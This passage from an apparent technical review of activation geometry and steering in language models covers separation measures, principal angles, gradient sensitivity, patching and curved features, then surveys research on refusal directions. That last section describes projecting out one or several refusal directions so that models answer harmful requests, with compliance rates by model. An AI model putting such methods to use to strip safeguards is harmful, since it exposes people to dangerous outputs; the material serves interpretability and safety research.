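The simplest remedy is to divide by activation length. Dividing a whole layer by its average length removes the overall growth. Dividing each activation by its own length also discards any information in the length, for example if refusals tend to have longer activations. With either method, a massive activation can distort the comparison, because if one coordinate accounts for most of the length at some layers, division shrinks everything else there.

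Signal-to-noise ratios divide δ by the spread within the classes instead. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, defines the separation at a layer as

S = ‖δ‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances within the two classes. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use the discriminability index d′, which counts only the spread along δ:

d′ = ‖δ‖ / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

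where s₊² and s₋² are the variances of the activations' components along δ.

Whitening transforms the activations so that every direction has variance one and orthogonal directions are uncorrelated. If both classes have covariance Σ, the distance between their means after whitening with Σ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where δ is the difference between the means before whitening.

The table compares these measures for five made-up layers with two coordinates. The singular value is that of the label covariance.

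| Layer | δ | Variances within each class | Singular value | S | d′ | Whitened distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1, 3 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: A with all activations doubled | (4, 0) | 4, 12 | 1.41 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C: A with a larger unrelated coordinate | (2, 0) | 1, 99 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D: A with the variances swapped | (2, 0) | 3, 1 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
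| E: A with a covariance of 1.5 | (2, 0) | 1, 3 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The doubling does not change any of the three ratios. Separation does not account for the direction of the spread, so A and D have the same score even though the classes overlap more in D. It also drops sharply in C because of a coordinate unrelated to the behaviour. Henry acknowledges both problems and chose the measure because it is simple and numerically stable.

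The index d′ avoids these two problems but uses only the direction δ. In E, a classifier could use the second coordinate to cancel some of the noise in the first, and only the whitened distance reflects this.

Whitening discards the most information. If it uses the overall covariance of the activations, it makes their spectrum completely flat, leaving no decay to compare. It also requires an invertible covariance matrix, and a matrix estimated from a few hundred texts in thousands of dimensions isn't invertible. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) therefore adds a small constant, 10⁻⁶ times the average eigenvalue, to the variance of every coordinate. Because this constant scales with the activations, it works the same way at layers whose activations differ in length.

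Whitening can still help detect a behaviour. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) classified five emotions in models that process text, audio and images, by assigning each activation to the nearest class mean. Accuracy was 24–40% on the raw activations, where one or two principal components dominated, and over 90% after whitening.

Noise also affects the ratios differently. With n texts per class and random labels, S is about √(2/n) at every layer, while d′ is about √(2·PR/n), where PR is the participation ratio of the activations within a class. With 128 texts per class, d′ is about 0.4 at a layer with a participation ratio of 10 and 1.0 at a layer with a ratio of 70. Layers with flatter spectra therefore get a higher d′ by chance. Measuring d′ on texts not used to compute δ removes this bias.

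Even on a common scale, a behaviour can be strong at several layers. Henry measured separation for seven concepts, such as sentiment and negation, in 35 models and found an average of 2.2 peaks per concept per model. In Pythia-1.4B, the separation of texts about temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12. The two-ended pattern in Gemma may therefore not be unusual. But the number of peaks depends on the detection rule, and Henry counted peaks that stood out by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum.

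### Principal angles

Two layers can have identical singular values but use different directions. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

To compute them, put orthonormal directions for the two subspaces in the columns of U and U′. The singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the angles, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) explains. For example, suppose the leading directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) at one layer, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87) at another. Then

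```
UᵀU′ =  1   0
        0   0.5
```

and the angles are 0° and 60°. The layers share one direction, and their second directions are 60° apart.

Researchers summarise the angles in several ways. The smallest angle, 0° here, shows only whether the subspaces share at least one direction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines, which gives 0.75. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of image generators, averages the squared cosines, which gives 0.625. This score is the average share of a vector's squared length that remains after projecting it from one subspace onto the other. Saha and colleagues use the same score for bootstrap stability.

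Each summary needs a baseline from random subspaces of the same size. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 0.004, but their smallest angle is only about 83°. With 100 dimensions each, it is about 72°. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* draws 1,000 random pairs of subspaces of the same rank and uses the fifth percentile of their smallest angles as its threshold. A stricter test would repeat the whole analysis with the labels shuffled the same way at every layer.

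Researchers also measure the angles between the subspaces for two behaviours or tasks at each layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* did this for tasks in which Llama calculates with cyclic concepts, and found that the subspaces for the answers overlapped more around layers 16–20, near an important step of the calculation at layer 18. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the overlap between two kinds of sycophancy rose from layer 14 until all their directions coincided at layer 34, while another pair remained the least aligned throughout.

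### Rotation between layers

Directions also rotate with depth. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked the difference in means for 17 concepts in 29 models. For each peak in separation, Henry compared the directions at the start and end of the surrounding stretch of layers, and the average absolute cosine was 0.285. Sampling noise explains little of this rotation, since directions computed from two halves of the texts at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97 in most of the models checked. However, Henry measured that figure at the peak, and estimates from the start of a stretch are probably noisier. Longer stretches also allow more rotation, so the average depends on how the method divides the layers.

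Some of the turning between layers is shared by many concepts. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that the directions for different concepts turned by about 29° per layer in small 12-layer transformers. A single rotation, fitted to ordinary activations without using the concepts, predicted the concept directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they had not moved.

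A large principal angle can therefore mean that the later layer uses new information or that it holds the same information in rotated directions. To separate these cases, one can first apply orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation R that brings the activations X at one layer as close as possible to the activations Y at another. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is LΣQᵀ, then R = LQᵀ. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses this method to align intermediate layers with a target layer. The fit should use texts other than those that define the behaviour, since otherwise the fit itself may make the behaviour's subspaces match.

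Alignment works less well between layers that are farther apart. In Oskin's models, the best rotation explained only 33% of the change from layer 1 to layer 6 and 38% of the change from layer 8 to layer 11, because the layers in between added a lot of new content.

For editing, the unaligned angle is often the relevant one. Adding the same vector at two layers uses the same coordinates at both, even if the behaviour's direction has turned between them. If it has turned by 60°, only half of the vector's length lies along the new direction.

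### Effective dimension by depth

Several studies from 2026 measured the effective dimension of activations at different layers on general prompts. This measures how many directions the activations vary along, not how many carry a particular behaviour.

Oskin trained nine copies of the 12-layer transformer, five of which were usable. In those five, the participation ratio fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Growing activations can't explain this, because multiplying all activations by a constant leaves the participation ratio unchanged.

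*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found less variation in two larger models. It computed the covariance of activations from 200 prompts and counted singular values above 0.01.

| Model | Dimensions of the residual stream | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4,096 | 57 | 59 | 63 |
| Qwen | 2,048 | 139 | 127 | 116 |

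The counts change by at most 17%, in opposite directions, and exclude the final layers, where Oskin saw the largest rise. With a fixed threshold of 0.01, growing activations could also push more singular values above the threshold unless the researcher normalises the activations first.

The choice of prompts can affect the number of directions more than depth does. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied five depths in each of 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda removed the direction of the token the model was about to predict and measured the participation ratio of the leading directions in what remained. In the ten instruction-tuned models, this ratio averaged 4.0 for prompts with one-token answers and 13.6 for the openings of stories. For the one-token prompts, its standard deviation across depths was at most 2.1 in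 any model. Wider residual streams did not have higher ratios.

The count for one-token answers is low partly because of how Guda built the prompt set, which has 14 groups of 16 prompts, with each group using different wordings that share the same meaning and answer. The count also covers only the strongest directions. After Guda removed those, the next group of directions had a participation ratio of about 10, and the remaining directions had a ratio of 33 to 65, depending on the model. A layer with a participation ratio of 4 can therefore contain dozens of weaker directions.

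The layer with the steepest spectrum may not be the one where a behaviour stands out most. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry tracked both the separation between classes and the share of variance on the first principal component across layers. In one example, the share of variance peaked well before the separation did.

### The strongest layer and the best layer to edit

Often no single layer is clearly strongest. Sadeghi and Becker compared the layer they had chosen for each model and concept with the best layer in a wider search, and the AUC for detecting the concept differed by at most 0.006. In Gemma, one of these AUCs had a 95% interval of 0.969 to 0.987, so sampling error alone could change which layer ranked first.

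Separation (d′) can help narrow the search for a layer to steer. On multiple-choice questions, Hundia and colleagues found that steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best of 22 layers. For free-form answers, it recovered 89% when they averaged activations over the response, but only 33% when they used the activation at the last token.

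Other studies found large mismatches. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Wang, Dang and colleagues detected emotions best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a direction for joy there raised the average probability of joy that a separate classifier assigned to the output by only 0.02. The paper reports an effect about 26 times as large from adding vectors at four earlier layers at once. Adding one at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much as at the last layer, though the 95% interval just included zero. The weak effect at the last layer is unsurprising, since no later layers can act on the change.

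*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared detection accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech recognition models, and found one case where the two were correlated and one where they were not. For speaker sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and detection was best at layer 9 while steering was best at layer 23. For speaker age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and detection was best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12.

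One reason for such mismatches is that later layers can undo an edit. In *Stories in Space* (2026), researchers steered a language model at a layer where classifiers were near their peak accuracy. The effect disappeared within a few layers, and the model's behaviour did not change. When they steered over a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

A later edit has an advantage for the same reason, so a layer can look special only because it is late. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry projected out concept directions either at the layer where separation peaked or just after the stretch of layers around that peak. The later edits left less separation at the model's final layer in 341 of 493 cases (69%). They did better than edits at other layers of similar depth in only 263 cases (53%), which is no better than chance.

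## Whether high-variance directions drive behaviour

The singular values of contrast vectors measure how far activations move when a behaviour appears, but not whether the later layers respond to that movement, which has to be measured separately.

### A strong direction with no effect

Suppose two pairs of texts give the contrast vectors (8, 1) and (8, −1), and the model's score for the behaviour is a contribution from other tokens plus 10 times the second coordinate.

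| Direction | Singular value | Share of squared size | Change in score per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 11.3 | 98% | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.4 | 2% | 10 |

The first coordinate is 8 higher whenever the behaviour is present, so it predicts the behaviour well. But the behaviour comes from the other tokens, and adding (1, 0) or projecting it out has no effect. The difference in means, (8, 0), points the same way, so it has no effect either. The weaker direction controls the score, although it doesn't consistently predict the behaviour.

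In a real model, removing a predictive direction can even have the opposite effect to the one expected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a stage of training at which a language model scored below chance on a forced choice. One direction encoded whether a name had already appeared and was a possible cause of the errors, in which case removing it should have raised accuracy. Removing it once lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230. Removing random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels left accuracy about the same.

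High-variance directions can also influence behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* used principal component analysis to find a direction that switched the output language, and this worked across several model families and sizes.

### Spectra built from sensitivity

Researchers measure influence directly with gradients. The gradient of a score s with respect to an activation, written ∇s, lists how fast s changes as each coordinate increases. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the score by about (∇s)ᵀv. If the gradients from many texts form the rows of a matrix, its leading right singular vectors are the directions to which the score is most sensitive. In the example, every gradient is (0, 10), so the only direction with a nonzero singular value is (0, 1). Ranking the directions by sensitivity therefore reverses their order in the table.

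Shafran and Geva apply the idea to all of a model's next-token probabilities at once. Their count of 23 to 47 sensitive directions is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues of

G = JᵀFJ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here p is the list of next-token probabilities, and J contains the derivatives of the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Adding αv changes the predicted distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about (α²/2)vᵀGv.

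The matrix F matters because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a direction can change the logits a lot without affecting the prediction. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studied the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. The directions with the smallest singular values accounted for a large share of the difference between the leading candidate tokens.

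Sensitivity alone doesn't make a direction useful for steering. Shafran and Geva split the effect of a small edit on a concept's probability into three factors:

- Capacity is how much the edit changes the output at all, √(vᵀGv).
- Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept's probability to change.
- Alignment is how well the change in the output matches the concept.

Across 50 concepts in four models, steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low than when it was high, and 95% less when responsiveness was low rather than high. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. A direction can therefore seem to have no effect because of the texts used to test it. While the output remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5%.

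The best direction also depended on context. In most of the models, the locally best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. Moving a direction to another context preserved at most 40% of its alignment.

Shafran and Geva then averaged G over texts and trained probes restricted to its 128 leading directions. This raised the median steering score by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore use many directions that help with prediction but barely influence the output. But the restricted probes often steered only about as well as the difference in means, so using gradients mostly corrected a weakness of probes.

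### The average gradient outer product

A similar-looking matrix measures something else. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ,

where f is a separate predictor trained to detect a behaviour from activations. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions that most affect the predictor's answer. The language model's later layers don't enter the formula, so M cannot show what drives the model's output. In the example above, a predictor would rely mainly on the first coordinate. M would therefore rank (1, 0) first, even though the model ignores it.

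Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compute M with a recursive feature machine:

1. Fit a nonlinear predictor (kernel ridge regression) that treats texts as similar if their activations are close together.
2. Compute M from the predictor's gradients.
3. Use M to redefine distance, so that differences along important directions count more, and repeat.

They take the leading eigenvectors as concept directions and steer by adding them at every layer.

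With a linear predictor f(h) = wᵀh, the gradient is w everywhere and M = wwᵀ, so the method returns the ordinary probe direction. Sadeghi and Becker distinguish this direction from the pattern the probe detects, which is Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of the activations. For the classical probe, that pattern points along the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker's best steering directions were closer to the difference in means, so a good predictor's gradients are not an obvious choice for steering.

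A nonlinear predictor can find directions that a difference in means misses. Suppose a behaviour is present when the first coordinate is far from zero on either side, so f(h) = h₁² detects it. If the activations are symmetric around zero, the class means are equal and the average gradient is zero. But M is not zero, because squaring removes the signs, and its only direction is (1, 0). Adding a fixed multiple of that direction wouldn't reliably produce the behaviour, since it pushes some activations away from zero and others towards it.

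The benefit for detection varied between datasets. With predictors combined across layers, Beaglehole and colleagues got 93.8% accuracy on HaluEval, compared with 93.5% for logistic regression. On FAVA, another hallucination dataset, they got 68.4% compared with 61.4%, with only 100 test examples per split. They also steered models towards programming languages, poetic style and other concepts, including some for which earlier contrastive methods had failed. The evidence that the directions influence the model comes from these steering tests, not from the eigenvalues of M. Later work applies the same matrix to refusal.

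### Which part of a steering vector has the effect

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, used the model's gradients to decompose a steering vector. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the setting. The prompt listed these labels as options A, B and C. They computed a difference in mean activations from pairs of texts with different labels. They took the activations just before the answer, at a layer about three quarters of the way through each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

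The first test of whether the vector promoted a label or a letter was to keep the vector fixed and reassign the letters among the labels. With the original letters, the vector raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the starting one by 4.63. After reassignment, it still favoured the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13, but its effect on the intended label ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Much of its apparent success at steering social judgements therefore came from promoting a letter.

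To locate that preference, they split the vector:

1. For each training prompt, compute the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits, and scale it to length one.
2. Stack the gradients and take the singular value decomposition.
3. Keep the smallest number of directions, out of 2, 4, 8 and 16, that holds at least 90% of the squared length of gradients from new prompts.
4. Split the steering vector into its projection onto these directions and the remainder, and add each part separately.

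The rule selected 4 directions for Llama, 8 for Mistral and Gemma, and 16 for Qwen. Each effect below is the change in the old target letter's probability minus the change in the old starting letter's probability, averaged over the five reassignments.

| Part added | Share of squared length | Effect | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 100% | 0.215 | 100% |
| Inside the sensitive subspace | 15.4% | 0.207 | 96.3% |
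| Remainder | 84.6% | 0.002 | 1.0% |
| Remainder, stretched to full length | n/a | 0.003 | 1.2% |

This is clear evidence that a component's size is a poor guide to its effect. The part inside the subspace is small but far larger than chance, since a random vector would have less than half a percent of its squared length there. Its direction also matters, because random vectors of the same length inside the subspace, drawn to match the activations' covariance, had an effect of only 0.009.

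Two directions were too few to capture the whole effect for a choice among three letters, even though such a choice has only two independent logit differences. The part inside the span of the two directions retained 73% of the effect, and the part outside it retained 20%. More directions were needed because the model's sensitivity varies between prompts.

The near-total split partly follows from how the directions were chosen. To first order, a vector can change the letter preference only through its overlap with the gradients, and the chosen directions hold 93% of the gradients' squared length. The experiment confirms that this approximation works at a realistic steering strength, but it doesn't locate the model's judgement about norms. The whole vector's effect on the intended label was only 0.018, and removing the letter-sensitive part didn't increase it. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset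 of everyday actions labelled bad, ok or good, steering followed the labels more than the letters, so the preference for letters isn't universal.

### Damage from loud and quiet directions

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether strong directions are riskier to edit. They computed directions for 27 concepts, such as male versus female and verb tenses, from pairs of single words. They then used the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the unembedding to split each direction into a "shouting" part, from the top tenth of the eigenvectors, and a "whispering" part, from the bottom tenth. For Gemma-2-2B, each tenth is about 230 eigenvectors.

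They added each part at four layers and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, on ten Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Strength | Rise in perplexity, shouting | Rise in perplexity, whispering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

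The high-variance part did more damage in the first three models but not in the last two. In Qwen at strength 20, the low-variance part did far more damage. Acharya and colleagues chose the strengths after seeing the full range of results. Some of these edits leave a model barely usable.

The high-variance directions, which have been suggested to encode grammar, predicted parts of speech better than the low-variance ones in six of eight models, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Both sets did much worse than the full activation, so grammatical information is spread across directions of high and low variance.

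"Variance" here refers to the unembedding's token vectors, not to activations. Each eigenvalue is the average squared change in the logits when the final activation moves one unit along the corresponding eigenvector. The experiment therefore compares directions that change the logits a lot with directions that change them little, so it is unsurprising that editing the first group does more damage. It doesn't test whether directions with high activation variance are more harmful to edit.

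### Pathways the model does not normally use

Even an edit that changes behaviour can mislead about which directions the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching, which replaces an activation's component along v with the component from another text:

h′ = h + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh)v.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" shows that a direction v can pass a patching test by combining a disconnected direction, which differs between the texts but has no effect, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but normally stays constant. In the paper's toy network, an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals x and the signal travels through the third coordinate. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from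 (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had replaced the third coordinate.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the correct answer was the recipient's name. They trained a single direction to carry the order of the two names. The second column shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

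| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of one MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a larger effect than patching the whole MLP, which suggests that the edit created a combination of values that doesn't occur naturally. The MLP turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem.

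Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary along some directions that the next weights map to zero, so a direction the model uses can have a disconnected part too. In the toy network, the part of the third coordinate's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the third coordinate's direction would fail the test even though the model uses it.

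That calculation leaves the vector at its original length. Scaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, gives the full 5. But it also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, so this version of the test doesn't distinguish the two in the toy network.

The two groups also read the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and note that the preference can fall by half without changing an answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often carry the same signal, so three components with this effect would change the answer. Both groups found a residual-stream direction that flipped at least 70% of answers, so their dispute matters more for edits inside an MLP than for steering the residual stream.

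Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of edit, including patching along a difference in means, moved activations outside their natural distribution. They call this harmless if later layers ignore the deviation and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, and they stress that the harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. An engineer who only wants to change an output may not care which pathway the edit uses, but the pathway matters a lot when counting the directions a model normally uses.

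### Curved features

Some features don't correspond to any fixed set of straight directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another, and use these circles to calculate with dates. If the seven days are evenly spaced, their covariance matrix has two equal nonzero eigenvalues, which correctly indicates two dimensions. But no single vector moves every day forward by one, because the required shifts point in seven different directions and average to zero. The edit has to be a rotation within the plane.

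On other curves, the participation ratio can overstate how many quantities vary. Suppose one quantity t varies evenly around a circle and the activation is (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t). The four coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio is 4, although only t varies. A flat spectrum can therefore come from a simple feature on a curved path. Here, t can still be read exactly from the first two coordinates after the last two are projected out.

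Curvature also affects steering. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied activations that encode a normal distribution over numbers. The researchers moved activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. When the model's predictions reached a mean of 500, their variance was too large. Moving along the curve through the intermediate activations shifted the mean and kept the variance close to its original value. Both paths had correct endpoints, so steering along a difference in means can pass through invalid states even when it connects two valid ones.

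*Curveball Steering* (2026) turns this into a general method. It maps activations into a space of polynomial features, finds principal components there, steers along a curved path and then restores the part of the activation that the components don't capture. The paper reports better results than with linear steering. As with nonlinear spectral editing, though, a fair test also needs a run that applies the mapping without steering.

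## How many directions carry refusal

Researchers have studied the dimension of refusal more than that of any other behaviour. Published answers range from one direction to more than five, partly because some studies count directions that each work alone and others count the directions that an edit must include.

### The single-direction result of 2024

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction mediates refusal in 13 open chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and are now several generations old.

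The researchers computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at each template token between the instruction and the answer, which gave them many candidate directions per model. They chose one by its effect on a separate set of instructions, not by its length or its share of the variance. A good candidate stopped refusals when they projected it out, caused refusals when they added it, and changed little else.

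They then projected the chosen direction out while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, and the edited models refused far fewer. When they added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, the models refused many of them. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

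Removing the direction had few side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

These results show that one direction can be enough, but they don't rule out others, because a difference in means is always a single direction. Arditi and colleagues call the work "more of an existence proof" and note that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Later work supports that doubt. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Zhao and co-authors found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. A model could still represent a request as harmful after it had stopped refusing it.

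The basic effect also appears in newer models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight, including two from the Qwen3.5 family. Appending certain text to a request made refusal more likely, and subtracting a single direction removed 41% to 92% of that increase. Half the dose always had a smaller effect. Adding the direction to the original requests raised the refusal score by 0.04 to 0.39, while random directions of the same length moved it by at most 0.02.

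### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient-based optimisation to find refusal directions instead of averaging activations. They optimised each direction so that adding more of it would make refusal steadily more likely, and projecting it out would stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. In seven models, projecting out this direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 40% less on average than projecting out the difference in means, so the difference in means is not the best single direction for refusal.

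They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone of dimension N contains every vector

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with n = N and every λ ≥ 0,

except zero, where the b's are perpendicular and have length one. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. A subspace would also contain −b₁, which should make refusal less likely, so the cone allows no negative amounts. Every direction in the cone has to meet the requirements by itself.

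The optimisation starts from a random basis and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the loss for directions drawn at random from the cone, and for the basis vectors themselves. The basis vectors lie on the edges of the cone, where performance tends to fail first.
2. Adjust the basis to lower the total loss, then make its vectors perpendicular again.

To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and projected them out one at a time. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the cone's dimension grew. This happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models, possibly because larger models have more room for perpendicular directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 1,536 in the smallest. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of a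 larger cone levelled off at four dimensions.

Any single direction in a five-dimensional cone works alone, so an edit needs only one of them. This can happen even if the model itself uses only one direction. Suppose the later layers compute a refusal score wᵀh, where w has length one. Adding a direction r of length one raises the score by wᵀr, so any r at less than a right angle to w raises it. If w lies in the middle of a five-dimensional cone, its lowest cosine with any direction in the cone is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which occurs at the basis vectors. Every direction in the cone therefore has at least that fraction of the effect of w.

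Projection is a harder test than addition. If activations for harmful and harmless requests differ only along w, projecting out a basis vector removes just one fifth of that difference. The success of projection throughout the cones is therefore better evidence for several mechanisms. It isn't conclusive, because a small reduction could be enough to make the model comply with requests that it only just refuses.

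### Perpendicular directions can interact

Projecting one direction out of an activation leaves its components along perpendicular directions unchanged at that point in the model, but it can change them in later layers. Suppose the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, so that (2, 0) becomes (2, 2). If we project out (1, 0) before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 0) and the layer doesn't change it, so the later component along (0, 1) is 0 instead of 2.

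Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that is perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They tracked how strongly the activations for 128 harmful instructions expressed each direction. Projecting out either direction made the activations in later layers express the other less strongly.

They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent if projecting out either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. By penalising violations, they found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the one before, but all had much larger effects than random vectors.

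In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out more of these directions together kept increasing the effect, and with four or more the effect was larger than from projecting out the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers gave no such increase. This is good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal in that model. Wollschläger and colleagues also found text inputs that reduced the activations' similarity to one of the independent directions, so text can affect that direction without an edit to the activations. However, their penalty covers only the last token, and they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

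Different sets of weight edits can also make a model refuse. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for choosing a small set of such edits. In four models, both sets worked, even though the top 1% of choices from the two methods overlapped by only 3–6%. This was still about ten times the overlap with a random choice.

### More directions in larger Qwen 3 models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) measures how an edit's effect grows as it removes more directions. The directions are the leading eigenvectors of an average gradient outer product. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that a model answered with harmful information.

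| Model | No edit | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0 | 6 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 77 | 75 | 96 |

Winninger concludes that one direction is enough in the smaller Qwen 3 models but not at 8 billion parameters or more. The 4B model is a borderline case, since three directions had a much larger effect than one. At 14B, even five directions had little effect.

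A single direction was weak in the larger models whichever way Winninger found it. Projecting out the difference in means gave only 7% at 8B and 6% at 14B. Adding more directions helped more with some methods than with others. In the 8B model, five directions from a concept cone gave 34%, and five differences in means from different topics gave 37%, compared with 73% for the gradient method. Winninger fitted the cones with the model's reasoning mode switched off, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

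Size alone probably doesn't explain the trend. One direction had a large effect on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is almost as large as Qwen 3 8B but does not reason at length before answering. In the 2024 experiments, removing one direction was about as effective in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen as in the 7-billion-parameter one. Reasoning or newer safety training might make refusal harder to remove. However, the small Qwen 3 models also reason, and four models from one family are too few to separate these causes.

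The eigenvalues poorly predicted the effect of steering with each eigenvector. When Winninger steered Qwen 3 8B with each of the first five eigenvectors separately, the first made the model refuse harmless requests. The second made it refuse some of them but soon made it produce nonsense. The third and fourth did almost nothing, and the fifth never caused a refusal. Not all the directions that helped to stop refusals could therefore cause them.

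The edit removed the first direction completely, but each later one only in proportion to its eigenvalue. If the fifth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, the edit removes only a tenth of the component along the fifth direction. A steep drop in the eigenvalues would therefore make later directions look unimportant even if they matter, which could explain part of the weak result at 14B.

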